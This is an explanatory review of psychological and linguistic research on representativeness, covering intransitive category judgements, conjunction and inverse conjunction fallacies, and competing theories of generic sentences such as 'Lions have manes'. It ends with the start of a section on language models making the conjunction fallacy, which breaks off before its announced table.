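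Of the 18 students who counted lamps as furniture, 15 said that a car headlight was a lamp but not furniture. Psychologists call such answers intransitive, because people accept "A is a B" and "B is a C" but not "A is a C". When students had accepted the general statement, such as "a lamp is furniture", 22% of their judgements about objects were intransitive. Even though chairs are very typical furniture, 13 of the 20 students said that a ski lift's chair was a chair but not furniture.

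A second experiment with other categories produced a similar figure, 21%. All 17 students who consistently accepted birds as a kind of pet said that a vulture was a bird but not a pet. When the students judged the general statements again at the end, they were as confident in them as before. Hampton chose the objects to produce such answers about a quarter of the time, so these percentages do not show how common the answers are in everyday life.

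Hampton's explanation is that people categorise by similarity. A car seat has a back and a seat, like a chair, and a chair has legs and is found in homes, like other furniture. But the features a car seat shares with a chair differ from those a chair shares with other furniture.

Some of the words might have two meanings, so that a headlight is a "lamp" in one sense and a bedside light is a "lamp" in another. In that case, students who kept to the household sense should have denied that a headlight was a lamp. Hampton checked this with 44 objects that produced many intransitive answers but also many others. In 230 of the other answers, students rejected the object from both categories, as this explanation predicts, but in 232 they accepted it in both. Hampton concluded that double meanings could explain no more than half of the cases.

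The statements did not contain the word "all". Hampton thought the students had understood them as "typically, a chair is furniture" and had not been illogical. The experiments therefore show that people judge by the idea of a category, not that they contradict themselves.

### Chess and guppies

The conflict is clearer with combined categories. In *Generics as reflecting conceptual knowledge*, Hampton (2012) describes studies in which people judged whether activities were sports, games, or "sports that are also games". People said that chess was not a sport, but they included it among the sports that are also games. They often put things in a combined category that they had excluded from one of its parts, and did the reverse much less often. Inconsistency about borderline cases could not explain the difference.

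People also judged categories joined by "or" inconsistently. They thought mushrooms were poor examples of vegetables and never called them fruit, yet rated them highly as members of "fruit or vegetables".

A similar judgement about typicality need not be a mistake. In 1981 Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith pointed out that a guppy is a better example of a pet fish than it is of a pet or of a fish. Typical pets are warm and cuddly, and typical fish are bigger and are eaten. A guppy fits neither description, but it is what people expect a pet fish to be.

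Osherson and Smith used the guppy to criticise attempts to combine prototypes with fuzzy set theory, in which a thing can belong partly to a set. Under the usual rule, a thing's degree of membership in "A and B" is the lower of its degrees in A and in B. If a guppy scores 0.4 as a pet and 0.6 as a fish, it can score only 0.4 as a pet fish, which is clearly too low for its typicality.

Hampton proposes instead that people build a new prototype from the two old ones. They pool the features of both, keep any that seem essential, and give each of the others the average of its two weights. They then drop the weak features and use general knowledge to remove conflicts and add anything missing. Chess may match the resulting idea of a "sport that is also a game" better than it matches the idea of a sport. That is a reasonable judgement of similarity, but people make a mistake if they use it to decide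 what belongs to the category.

### How closely typicality and probability agree

Shafir, Smith and Osherson (1990), in *Typicality and reasoning fallacies*, tested whether typicality predicts errors about probability across many problems, since earlier evidence came mainly from Linda, Bill and a few others. They wrote 14 short descriptions of people. On scales from 0 to 1, one group of 54 students rated how typical each person was of various categories, and another group of 56 rated how likely the person was to belong to them. The table gives average ratings for two of the descriptions, a version of Linda and a former student leader called Ralph.

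| Person and category | Typicality | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Linda: bank teller | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Linda: feminist bank teller | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Linda: teacher | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Linda: feminist teacher | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| Ralph: construction worker | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Ralph: construction worker and president of a local labour union | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Ralph: lawyer | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Ralph: lawyer and president of a local labour union | 0.58 | 0.51 |

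Adding a detail raised the judged probability most when it greatly improved a poor match, as "feminist" did for "bank teller". It lowered the probability when it spoiled a good match, as the union did for Ralph the lawyer. Over 28 such comparisons, changes in typicality and probability had a correlation of 0.83.

This correlation is more informative than the number of errors. Students who rated probability made the conjunction error in an average of 7.5 of 14 comparisons, which random noise might produce. But noise alone would not explain why the size of the error correlated with another group's ratings of typicality.

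Shafir and colleagues doubted that the first group were judging probability when they rated typicality. People who make the conjunction error sometimes regret it when reminded that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers, but the researchers had never met anyone who took back the judgement that Linda is more typical of feminist bank tellers than of bank tellers.

They suggested instead that typicality might itself be a reversed conditional probability, as Gigerenzer and Hoffrage later proposed for representativeness. This idea has a problem when applied to how typical one category is of another. It would make the typicality of young lawyers as conservatives equal to the probability that a conservative is a young lawyer, which cannot exceed the probability that a conservative is a lawyer. No kind of lawyer could then seem more typically conservative than lawyers in general, though some kinds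 presumably do.

Shafir and colleagues also found an error in which people judge a statement about a broad category more probable than the same statement about a narrower category within it. Students imagined interviewing a varied group of people in a shopping mall, then judged the probability of statements such as "Every single lawyer in the group is conservative" and "Every single young lawyer in the group is conservative". The first cannot be more probable than the second, because if every lawyer is conservative, every young lawyer is too.

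All 40 students at the University of Michigan nevertheless rated the broader statement as more probable in at least one pair, and did so in an average of 10.1 of the 15 pairs. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the average was 5.6 pairs, and only 2 of 47 students never made the error. The MIT students gave a 50% chance that every athlete in the group was strong, but only about a 30% chance that every unsuccessful athlete was. They also rated typicality, and across the 15 pairs the differences in typicality correlated with the differences in probability at 0.87.

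### The modifier effect

Connolly, Fodor and colleagues (2007), in *Why stereotypes don't even make good defaults*, found that people tend to rate a sentence about a category as less likely to be true when its subject has a modifier, an added word such as "solitary". For example, people rated "solitary penguins live in cold climates" as less likely than "penguins live in cold climates". If people judged such sentences by imagining an ordinary candle and changing only its price and colour, they would find "Expensive purple candles are made of wax" as likely as "Candles are made of wax".

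Ratings fall further when the modifier is unusual. *Default Inheritance in Modified Statements* reports that in a later repetition of the experiment, average ratings fell from 8.31 for plain sentences to 7.51 with a typical modifier, 6.59 with an unusual one and 6.27 with two unusual ones.

Connolly and colleagues took the effect as evidence against theories in which people build the idea of a purple candle from the prototype of a candle. In their reply, *On prototypes as defaults*, Jönsson and Hampton (2007) pointed out that several of these theories allow a modifier to weaken other features. They also had people compare the plain and modified sentences directly, and people called them equally likely in 60% to 69% of cases. Most of those who preferred the plain sentence said either that it was more sensible to say or that they knew something relevant about the modified category.

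The effect does not always depend on typical features. Hampton reports that adding "striped" made people less confident even that catfish are fish. When people first read a short text that made the modified category seem genuine, the effect remained only for features that could easily be different. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from people wondering what an unfamiliar phrase refers to and why anyone would mention it.

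Rating the modified sentence lower is not a logical error either. "Candles are made of wax", unlike "All candles are made of wax", can be true even if a few candles are made of something else, and the expensive purple ones might be among those few.

### The inverse conjunction fallacy

If all sofas have backrests, then all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests. Jönsson and Hampton (2006) found that people often accept the general sentence but reject the specific one, an error they called the inverse conjunction fallacy. People who commit it think a property is more likely to be true of everything in a broader category than of everything in a narrower one, whereas in the ordinary conjunction fallacy they think an individual is more likely to belong to the narrower category.

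The researchers wrote 28 pairs of sentences, each with a general and a specific version. The specific version added two modifiers to the category, as in "expensive purple candles" instead of "candles". The modifiers were unusual for the category but did not contradict the rest of the sentence. In the first experiment, 21 students in London each judged 14 general and 14 specific sentences, and no student saw both sentences from the same pair. They answered yes or no and rated their confidence from 1 to 10.

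The students accepted 72% of the general sentences but only 51% of the specific ones. When they accepted a sentence, their average confidence was 7.8 for general sentences and 6.3 for specific ones.

Different people judged the two sentences in each pair, so this result does not show that anyone contradicted themselves. In the second experiment, each of 21 students judged both sentences in 14 pairs, with an average of 18 sentences between them. The students accepted the general sentence 210 times, and in 56 of those cases (27%, or 20% of all pairs) they rejected the specific one. They accepted only the specific sentence in 8% of pairs, so careless answering cannot explain all of these rejections.

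Even when they accepted both sentences, they were usually more confident in the general one. This is also inconsistent, because if the general sentence is true, the specific one must be true as well.

Later experiments presented the two sentences together. In one, 18 students judged whether one sentence was more likely to be true or both were equally likely. In another, 19 students judged whether each sentence was true or false.

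| How students judged the sentences | Favoured the general sentence | Favoured the specific sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, with other sentences in between | 20% | 8% |
| Which is more likely, side by side | 46% | 4% |
| True or false, side by side | 12% | 4% |

In the yes-or-no and true-or-false tasks, "favoured" means that the student accepted only that sentence. The 46% comes from a different kind of question, where even a slight preference counted, so it does not show that presenting the sentences together made people less logical. The other pairs in that experiment may also have encouraged students to choose, because one sentence was usually meant to be more plausible than the other, as with "All guns are dangerous" and "All plastic replica guns are dangerous".

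The true-or-false version reduced the error but did not eliminate it. Jönsson and Hampton had found that some people doubted whether six of the specific categories, such as "futuristic fruit wagons", belonged to the general ones. Without those six pairs, the error rate fell from 12% to 9% and was no longer clearly higher than the rate of opposite answers. Leaving them out made little difference to the results of the first two experiments.

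Jönsson and Hampton's explanation is that people consider how strongly a feature belongs to their idea of the category, rather than searching for exceptions. Having a backrest is an important part of the idea of a sofa but not of the idea of an uncomfortable handmade object. If people average the feature's importance in the two ideas, it will seem less important for an uncomfortable handmade sofa, and they will be less willing to say that all such sofas have it.

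Another possibility is that the specific sentence reminds people of exceptions. "All old Egyptian coins are made of metal" might make someone think of ancient coins made of other materials. If so, people who judged that sentence first should then reject "All coins are made of metal" too. In the second experiment, students were no less likely to make the error when the specific sentence came first (23% of pairs) than when it came second (17%).

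People might also reject a sentence about jungle ravens because they doubt that jungle ravens exist. Independent judges rated whether each specific category was real, and people did not make more errors on the categories that the judges doubted.

### Does "all" mean all?

People often use "all" loosely. Someone who says that all the shops are shut may know of one that is open. If "all sofas" means "almost all sofas", a person can consistently accept the general sentence and reject the one about uncomfortable handmade sofas, which might be the exceptions.

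Jönsson and Hampton tested this by giving 69 students one of four wordings: "all sofas", "all sofas always", "every single sofa" and "100% of sofas". Overall, the students accepted 72% of the general sentences and 60% of the specific ones. The gap was about 15 percentage points for "all" and "every single", and about 10 points for "all ... always" and "100%".

The differences between the wordings were not statistically significant, but each group had fewer than 20 students, and the researchers acknowledged that the experiment could not reliably detect a difference of five points. The experiment shows that the effect persists with stronger wording, though wording may still make some difference. People also use "every single" and "100%" to exaggerate, so some students may have read these phrases loosely too.

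Hampton describes a 2006 study with Ou Lan in which "all" did make a difference. Without "all", adding a modifier lowered the average rating of how likely a sentence was to be true from 7.5 to 5.6 on a ten-point scale. With "all", it lowered the rating by only 0.9 points. People were also generally less willing to accept sentences with "all", so they had not ignored the word.

The best evidence that students did not read "every single" loosely comes from Shafir and colleagues, who explained the phrase before their students began. They contrasted the probability that every single car on a motorway at rush hour is American-made with the proportion of cars that are. The MIT students put the proportion at 57% on average, and the probability at almost zero. The students clearly understood that one foreign car would make the statement false, but most still made errors about lawyers and athletes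 a few minutes later.

Loose reading probably explains some of the answers about sofas, especially since the error became much rarer when students judged the two sentences side by side. It does not explain the MIT students' errors well.

### Representativeness or concepts in general

Shafir and colleagues tested the representativeness heuristic most directly. They asked people to judge probability, measured typicality separately, and found that typicality predicted the probability judgements. In their study, typicality is representativeness applied to a person and a category, or to two categories.

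The other results go beyond the heuristic. Hampton's students were deciding what to call a headlight, not estimating a probability. In 2007, Jönsson and Hampton suggested that people commit the inverse conjunction fallacy by judging representativeness, but they did not ask anyone how representative backrests were of the two kinds of sofa. Their explanation relies on how important a feature is to an idea, which may differ from how well a case resembles a category.

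A similar pattern appears in arguments about unfamiliar properties. People think "All robins have sesamoid bones, therefore all birds do" is a stronger argument than "All robins have sesamoid bones, therefore all ostriches do". But if all birds have these bones, ostriches must have them too. Most people know nothing about sesamoid bones, so they are unlikely to be thinking of exceptions. They seem to find the first argument stronger because robins are more like birds in general than like ostriches.

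A more accurate account is therefore that people often reason from their ideas of categories, and that the representativeness heuristic is this kind of reasoning applied to probability. This account covers more cases but predicts less, because it does not specify which features of an idea will matter.

It has one advantage over the theory that conjunction errors come from judging how much the evidence supports an added detail. Jönsson and Assarsson (2016), in *A problem for confirmation theoretic accounts of the conjunction fallacy*, argue that this theory cannot explain the inverse fallacy, because people receive no evidence about sofas that could support one sentence more than the other. The objection matters only if the two fallacies have the same cause, which nobody has established.

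People who reason from their idea of a category can still reason about its members when something draws their attention to those members. Jönsson and Hampton cite Steven Sloman's experiments, in which people judged an argument from all animals to all mammals as stronger than one from all animals to all reptiles, though both conclusions must follow. When Sloman added a statement that the smaller category belonged to the larger one, such differences disappeared.

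## Representativeness in the meaning of generic sentences

Generic sentences, or generics, such as "Candles are made of wax", express a generalisation without a word like "all", "most" or "some". They can be true despite exceptions, as "Birds fly" is true even though penguins can't fly. Linguists and philosophers still disagree about what makes a generic true. One proposal is that the feature it describes must be representative of the group, which would make representativeness part of what generics mean.

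### More males than manes

People accept "Lions have manes" but not "Lions are male", even though more lions are male than maned, since only adult males have manes. If acceptance depended only on how many lions have the feature, people who accept the first sentence would also accept the second.

Other generic sentences are just as hard to explain by how common the property is. "Birds lay eggs" is true, although only adult females do. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" seems true, although few ticks carry it. "Germans are right-handed" sounds wrong, although most Germans are.

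If a generic is about normal members of the group, normal ducks must be female for "Ducks lay eggs" to be true, and male for "Ducks have colourful feathers" to be true. Some theorists reply that each sentence is about a suitable subgroup of ducks. Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez (2024) recount in *Generics as Expectations* that the philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie objected to this reply because "Ducks are female" would then also be true, since it could be about the female ducks.

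### Cohen's two readings

The linguist Ariel Cohen argues that generics are ambiguous. On the absolute reading, "Lions have manes" means that a lion is more likely than not to have a mane, or P(mane | lion) > 0.5. *Generics, Frequency Adverbs, and Probability* defines this probability as the share of lions with manes that would emerge if the series of lions continued indefinitely, so a coincidence among existing members does not make a generic true. If every Supreme Court judge happened to have a prime Social Security number, "Every Supreme Court judge has a prime Social Security number" would be true, but the generic "Supreme Court judges have prime Social Security numbers" would not be.

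A lasting majority is not always enough either. People reject "Books are paperbacks" but accept "Books are usually paperbacks". Cohen (2004), in *Generics and Mental Representations*, explains this by also requiring that the feature be about equally common in every part of the group that people naturally distinguish. Hardbacks are one such part, and none of them is a paperback. Similarly, a visitor told that "Israelis speak English" could fairly complain after staying in a town where nobody did, even if most Israelis do.

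Neither condition allows "Lions have manes", since most lions have no mane and no lioness has one. Cohen accounts for such sentences with a relative reading, which requires only that the feature be more common in the group than among the relevant alternatives.

In *Relative Readings of Many, Often, and Generics*, Cohen finds the same reading in sentences with "many". By 1984, Scandinavians had won 14 of the 81 Nobel Prizes in literature. The winners are a minute share of all Scandinavians, but "Many Scandinavians have won the Nobel Prize in literature" can still be true because that share is higher than in the world as a whole. Two or three winners might be enough to make the same sentence true of Andorrans, who number only about 60,000.

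The relative reading requires the contingency ΔP (the group's share minus the comparison group's) to be greater than zero. This solves the puzzle about lions, as some invented figures show.

| Sentence | Share of lions | Share of other animals | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lions have manes | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Lions are male | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

However, Leslie and colleagues pointed out that the relative reading also makes true some sentences that people reject, such as "Dogs have three legs." Owners look after dogs that have lost a leg, while a three-legged wolf or fox would probably die, so having three legs is more common among dogs. Cohen could reply that this sentence has only the absolute reading, but he would then need a rule for which sentences have which reading.

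### Leslie's default generalisations

Leslie thinks that generics express the mind's default way of generalising, which people have before they learn to speak. This would explain why young children use generics before they master words such as "all" and "most". As Ralston describes in *Reconceptualising the Psychological Theory of Generics*, Leslie associates this default with fast, intuitive thinking that is insensitive to quantities.

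On this account, what a generic requires depends on the feature:

- If people expect every group of that sort to have some feature of the kind in question, such as a way of reproducing, only some members need to have it. For artefacts and social groups, it must be their function or purpose.
- If the feature is striking, as dangerous features are, some members must have it and the others must be disposed to have it.
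- In all other cases, almost every member must have it.

The exceptions must also be negative, meaning that they lack the feature without having an equally notable one instead. Lionesses are negative exceptions to "Lions have manes" because they simply lack manes. "Lions are male" is false because lionesses have an equally notable feature instead, which is being female.

These conditions fit the familiar examples well, but this is partly because Leslie designed separate conditions for different kinds of example. They also make the truth of a generic sentence depend on psychology, since whether a feature is striking depends on who is judging it.

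### Weak evidence and strong conclusions

In 2010 Andrei Cimpian, Amanda Brandone and Susan Gelman compared the evidence people need to accept a generic with what they conclude from one. Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues describe the study in *Giving Generic Language Another Thought*. Some participants read that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches, an imaginary kind of animal, had purple feathers, and judged whether "Lorches have purple feathers" was true. Others read only the generic and estimated the percentage of lorches with purple feathers. Other groups did the same tasks with "Most lorches have purple feathers".

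| | Average percentage at which people accepted the sentence | Average percentage people inferred from it |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | About 69% | About 96% |
| "Most" | About 77% | 78% |

When people heard a generic, but not a sentence with "most", they seemed to infer that the property was much more common than it had to be for them to accept the sentence. If so, generics could spread exaggerated beliefs. A speaker might say "Lorches have purple feathers" because 60% of lorches do, and listeners would conclude that nearly all do.

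But the figures in the first column are averages of the percentages people accepted, not the lowest percentages they would accept. Someone who accepted the generic at all five levels would average 50%, though 10% was evidently enough. Someone who used "most" correctly would accept it at 70% and 90%, an average of 80%, though anything over half is enough. The close match for "most" may therefore be a result of the method.

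Kevin Reuter, Eleonore Neufeld and Guillermo Del Pinal avoided this problem by asking people to set the lowest acceptable percentage on a continuous scale. They again found a gap for generics, but also for "most", "some", "usually" and "typically". This is not so surprising, since someone who asks for "some lemons" usually expects more than one, even if one would strictly satisfy the request.

### Van Rooij's theory

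Van Rooij proposed in 2018 that all generics have the same kind of meaning, and later developed the idea with Katrin Schulz. A generic is true if the feature is among the most representative of the group, where:

representativeness = ΔP × intensity

Intensity is how strong an emotional reaction the feature causes. If all the features under consideration have the same intensity, only ΔP matters.

A generic is false if some relevant alternative is much more representative. Van Rooij also takes ΔP to be positive whenever a generic is true. This second requirement is needed to rule out "Lions are male", because male and female both have a ΔP of zero, so neither is more representative than the other.

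Intensity helps explain generics about rare dangers. Suppose 2% of ticks carry Lyme disease and no other animals do, so ΔP is 0.02. If the intensity of carrying a disease is 20, compared with 1 for an ordinary feature, then the representativeness of carrying Lyme disease for ticks is 20 × 0.02 = 0.4, the same as that of manes for lions.

Van Rooij suggests that a feature can also be striking because it is unusual, and measures this by log₂(1/P), where P is how common the feature is overall. The score is 1 for a feature that half of all people have, and 6 for one that 1 in 64 have. This could explain why "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" seems true even if few French people eat it.

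Features that are common everywhere cause the opposite problem. If 99% of dogs and 90% of the animals in the comparison group have four legs, ΔP is only 0.09, though "Dogs have four legs" is clearly true. Here van Rooij uses the relative difference (ΔP divided by its largest possible value), which is 0.9. Manes still score 0.4, because no other animals in the example have them. "Germans are right-handed" still scores zero, as does any sentence about a feature that is equally common elsewhere.

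A weakness of the theory is that it gives no scale for emotional intensity. The value of 20 for Lyme disease is invented, and a large enough value would give any rare danger a high score.

### Three-legged dogs and peacocks

Van Rooij's theory is stricter than Cohen's relative reading, because it also compares the feature with alternatives. People tell dogs from other pets by whether they bark, not by whether they have three legs. "Dogs have three legs" is therefore false, even if three-legged dogs are more common than three-legged wolves or hamsters.

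However, the same facts about dogs are a problem for "Dogs have four legs". Suppose 98% of dogs have four legs and 2% have three, while the figures for wolves and foxes are 99.5% and 0.5%. ΔP for having four legs is then −0.015, which would make the sentence false. Van Rooij avoids this by comparing dogs with a wider range of animals, including birds and fish. This comparison is reasonable, but the theory needs a way to choose it before the result is known.

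Van Rooij's theory does better with "Peacocks have fantastic blue-green tails" and "Peacocks lay eggs", which are both true if "peacocks" includes the females. No single bird both has the tail and lays eggs, so the sentences cannot both describe a typical peacock, but the theory applies to each feature separately. If half of peacocks have the tail and no other animals do, ΔP is 0.5. If half of peacocks lay eggs and 20% of other animals do, ΔP is 0.3.

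The comparison group matters here too. If half of all other birds lay eggs, ΔP for peacocks relative to them is zero. Leslie also pointed out that people accept "Peacocks have fantastic blue-green tails and lay eggs". No peacock has both features, so van Rooij has to treat the sentence as two separate generics joined by "and".

### The objection to stereotype theories

Linguists largely abandoned the idea that generics express stereotypes after Manfred Krifka and colleagues criticised it in 1995. One of their objections was that a stereotype is a widely shared idea, whereas the truth of a generic depends on the facts. For example, "Snakes are slimy" is false even in a community where everyone believes it.

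Van Rooij replies that the probabilities in the theory are actual frequencies, not beliefs. If snakes are not slimy, ΔP is not positive and the generic is false. This answers the objection for ΔP but not for intensity, which still depends on how people feel. If two communities differed in how much they feared Lyme disease, "Ticks carry Lyme disease" could be true in one and false in the other, even though the ticks were the same.

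Krifka and colleagues also argued that people have stereotypes only of well-known groups, while generics can be about any group. The objection does not apply to van Rooij's account, since ΔP can be calculated for an unfamiliar group as easily as for a familiar one.

Their remaining objection was that a generic can contradict a stereotype and still be true in some conversations. If someone claims that no Indian eats beef, another person can truthfully answer, "Indians *do* eat beef", even if few of them do. Van Rooij suggests that the comparison group here is the Indians who do not eat beef. None of them has the feature, so ΔP is positive if any Indians eat beef. This gives the right result, but only by choosing a comparison group to suit the sentence.

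### From representative to probable

These conditions are weak, so van Rooij has to explain why people infer so much from a generic about an unfamiliar group. Van Rooij proposes that they rely on the representativeness heuristic. Listeners learn from a generic that a feature is representative of a group, and they mistake this for information about how probable the feature is. On this account, "Lorches have purple feathers" can be true when few lorches have them, but listeners mistakenly conclude that nearly all do.

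Van Rooij adds the availability heuristic for frightening features, which come to mind easily and so seem more common than they are. People also tend to interpret an association as a cause. For example, someone who hears "Women are more nurturing than men" may conclude that women are more nurturing by nature, and then expect nearly every woman to be so.

The formula alone does not produce an overestimate. ΔP is the true share minus another share, so it can never be larger than the true share, and neither can the relative difference. If 40% of lions have manes, a person who took ΔP to be the probability would say at most 40%. To explain an answer such as 96%, the theory needs the function that psychologists use to turn the strength of an association into a probability. This function usually turns any positive ΔP into a probability above one half, but how far above depends on how steep the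 function is, which the theory does not specify.

This case also differs from the Linda problem, where readers can compare Linda with a stereotype. Someone who hears about lorches knows nothing else about them, so has nothing to compare. The listener may simply be thinking of other generics, many of which are true of almost the whole group.

The gaps that Reuter and colleagues found for "most" and "usually" are more evidence against a special explanation for generics. These words describe how common something is, not how distinctive it is, yet listeners infer that it is more common than the words require.

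In a later study, the same researchers found that cooperative speakers who had to communicate a percentage tended to choose a sentence from which listeners would infer roughly the right figure. Someone who knows that 52% of lorches have blue feathers may agree that "Most lorches have blue feathers" is true, but will probably say "about half". If speakers usually behave this way, a strong interpretation is often sensible. But speakers whose goals conflicted with their listeners' chose misleading sentences when doing so served their own goals.

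### Does danger make a generic easier to accept?

Leslie and van Rooij both predict that people will accept a generic about a dangerous feature more readily than one about an equally common harmless feature. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024) tested this in three preregistered experiments followed by a survey, reported in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, where "impact" means how dangerous a feature is.

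In the first experiment, participants saw two grids of 25 animals of the same species, one from each of two islands. The grids showed how many animals on each island had a harmless feature, such as dark blue wings, or a dangerous one, such as being highly aggressive. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how "assertable" a generic about each island's animals was.

The second experiment replaced the grids with text and dropped the comparison between islands. Participants read, for example, that 32% of stag beetles in the Galapagos had a sting full of venom that made human skin turn black and die. The third experiment used the same kind of text but asked whether the generic was true or false, because people may not know what "assertable" means.

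Danger made people slightly more willing to accept the generics in all three experiments. The last column of the table shows how much more common a harmless feature would have to be to have the same effect.

| Experiment | Participants | Judgement | Effect of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grids | 329 | Assertability | 3 to 4 percentage points |
| Text | 289 | Assertability | About 3 points |
| Text | 321 | True or false | Almost 10 points |

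In the true-or-false experiment, people nearly always accepted a generic if half the animals had the feature, even if it was harmless. When 12% had the feature, the estimated chance of acceptance was roughly 40% if it was harmless and 50% if it was dangerous. People can therefore accept a generic when few of the animals have the feature, even if it is harmless, and danger raises acceptance too little to explain why a generic about a very rare feature would seem clearly true.

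The grids also allow a test of ΔP, which gives the feature's prevalence on the two islands equal and opposite weight. An extra percentage point on the other island should therefore reduce support for a generic about one island's bats as much as an extra point on their own island increases it. For harmless features, the other island's estimated effect was in the predicted direction but only about a tenth as large as that of the bats' own island. The relative difference can give the bats' own island more weight, but not consistently this much more.

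An earlier study by Federico Cella and colleagues found no significant effect of danger. Mirabile and colleagues reanalysed its data and included some participants whom the original researchers had left out, partly because their answers did show an effect. They found an effect equivalent to about five percentage points.

The survey asked 199 people about examples that linguists commonly use. Everyone accepted "Birds fly" and "Dogs bark", but acceptance of five generics about rare dangers, such as "Sharks attack bathers", ranged from 47% to 96%. Some of the examples that the theories are meant to explain are therefore less clearly true than linguists had assumed. The philosopher Rachel Sterken has argued that generics about rare features, such as "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", are false, and that people accept them by mistake. Only about 1% of mosquitoes carry the virus, but people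 may accept the sentence because they think the figure is much higher.

Experiments on what people infer from such generics are a more serious problem for van Rooij. If frightening features come to mind more easily than others, people should overestimate their frequency more. Dimitra Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues told children and adults that imaginary creatures called glippets "love to play with toys" or "love to play with fire", and asked whether another glippet would too. Neufeld and colleagues report that both age groups were less willing to expect this of another glippet when the feature was playing with fire. Perhaps they knew that people say such things about a group even when few of its members are dangerous, and allowed for this.

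### Meaning or judgement

Ralston thinks that Leslie's conditions describe the heuristics people use to decide whether a generic is true, not what makes it true. The difference is easier to see with "all". Many people accept that all sofas have backrests but deny that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do. The usual conclusion is that "all" has a simple meaning and people sometimes apply it wrongly. Ralston argues that theorists should treat strange judgements about generics the same way.

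There is good reason to doubt that every such judgement is correct. Sandeep Prasada and colleagues asked people to rate generics from −3 (definitely false) to 3 (definitely true). The average was 2.63 for "Birds have wings", 0.21 for "Books are paperbacks" and 0.04 for "Plants are ferns". A theory on which all these ratings are correct would imply that "Plants are ferns" is slightly more true than false.

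Ralston also objects that if a generic is true whenever the mind's default way of generalising leads people to accept it, nobody who relies on that default can be wrong. Yet Leslie wants to say that "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus" is true and "Muslims are terrorists" is false, even though some people accept both. It is also unclear what would make a generic true or false if two people's defaults led them to opposite judgements about it.

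Van Rooij's theory is less open to this criticism, because people can be wrong about the frequencies. But van Rooij and Ralston attribute different errors to the heuristic. Van Rooij takes "Ticks carry Lyme disease" to be true, and thinks people go wrong when they infer from it that most ticks carry the disease. Ralston thinks that the sentence may be false and that the error is accepting it. The inference would then be reasonable but start from a false premise.

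Judgements about truth cannot by themselves show which account is right, since both allow people to accept the same sentences. Ralston's comparison with "all" is also weaker than it looks. The answers about sofas are clearly mistakes because logic provides an independent standard for "all". Generics have no agreed standard, and Ralston does not propose one, so it is hard to say which judgements about them are errors.

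Some philosophers recommend avoiding generics about social groups because they encourage prejudice. If the prejudice comes from a general way of judging rather than from the meaning of generics, adding "some" or "many" may do little to change what people think.

### Generics as expectations

Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez think that a generic expresses a relation between a category and a feature, and that people use it to form expectations. For example, someone who learns that an animal is a bird expects it to fly, but drops that expectation on learning that it is a penguin. They do not ask when a generic is true.

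One account represents a category as a region in a space with dimensions such as size, colour and taste. The prototype is at the centre of the region, and similar things are close together. A feature of the prototype is more typical when the nearest thing without it is further from the prototype. "Elephants have trunks" is therefore stronger than "Elephants are grey", because a white elephant is more like the prototype than an elephant without a trunk is.

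This measure does not count cases, which Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez think is an advantage. Their example is "Turtles become 30 years old". Most turtles die young, but the sentence is acceptable because people think of an adult turtle.

For "Lions have manes", they add a measure of how diagnostic a feature is, meaning how well it distinguishes a category from similar ones. They divide the feature's typicality for lions by its typicality for felines in general. The idea is close to van Rooij's, but the formula does not work as intended because they assign negative typicality to any feature the prototype lacks. Suppose that having a mane has a typicality of 2 for lions and −3 for felines, and having whiskers has a typicality of 2 for both. The ratio is −0.67 for manes and 1 for whiskers, which makes whiskers more diagnostic of lions. Subtracting instead of dividing would give the intended order,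 with 5 for manes and 0 for whiskers.

Gärdenfors and Osta-Vélez treat generics about dangers as diagnostic generics that are more memorable because they also carry a negative emotion. Their account, like van Rooij's, combines distinctiveness with emotion, so the small effects of danger in the 2024 experiments are a problem for it too.

### Do generics have special effects?

Leslie's theory implies that people find generics easier to think with than sentences containing "all" or "most", and may confuse the two. In a 2011 study, Leslie, Sangeet Khemlani and Sam Glucksberg asked adults about false "all" sentences. Participants accepted 78% of those like "All tigers have stripes" and 51% of those like "All ducks lay eggs". They accepted only 13% of those like "All books are paperbacks", where the generic "Books are paperbacks" is also false. They seemed to ignore the word "all" and judge the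 generic instead.

Ignorance could explain some of these answers. Acceptance of sentences like "All ducks lay eggs" fell from 51% to 19% when participants had first answered questions such as whether male ducks lay eggs. Participants may also have taken "all ducks" to mean all the relevant ones, just as "everyone" in a story about a pie usually means everyone who ate it.

Lazaridou-Chatzigoga and colleagues tested this second explanation by varying both the context and the wording. In one story, a zoo had three tigers that were entirely white because of a rare gene. "Each tiger has stripes" should be false here because it is about those three tigers, while "All tigers have stripes" could still be about tigers in general. If people simply replaced every such sentence with a generic, the wording should make little difference, but it did make a difference, in the way the researchers had predicted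 from the meanings of the words.

Generics may also lead people to think that a group has a hidden nature, or essence, that explains what its members are like. In a 2012 study by Marjorie Rhodes and colleagues, children and adults read a picture book about imaginary people called Zarpies. Some read generics such as "Zarpies sleep in tall trees", while others read about one Zarpie at a time. Those who read generics were more likely to think that an adopted Zarpie child would take after its biological mother.

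This study compared generics only with sentences about individuals. When Elena Hoicka and colleagues added sentences with "most", both "Zarpies sleep in tall trees" and "Most Zarpies sleep in tall trees" led people to expect a new Zarpie to do so too. Neither sentence made them more likely to think that a Zarpie raised elsewhere would still sleep in tall trees.

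## Representativeness in language models and their text

A language model is a program that learns from a very large collection of human writing to predict text, and it answers questions by producing likely text. The human writing contains people's stereotypes as well as psychologists' papers about them, so a model could learn the mistakes, the corrections or both.

### The classic problems

Early language models made some of the famous mistakes in judging probability. In 2023, Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz found that GPT-3's answer to the Linda problem showed the conjunction fallacy (recounted in Jhang, 2026, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*).

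Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, gave sixteen classic problems to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. Each model answered each problem 100 times. The table shows how often the most advanced large model from each of the four companies answered correctly on the problems closest to representativeness.

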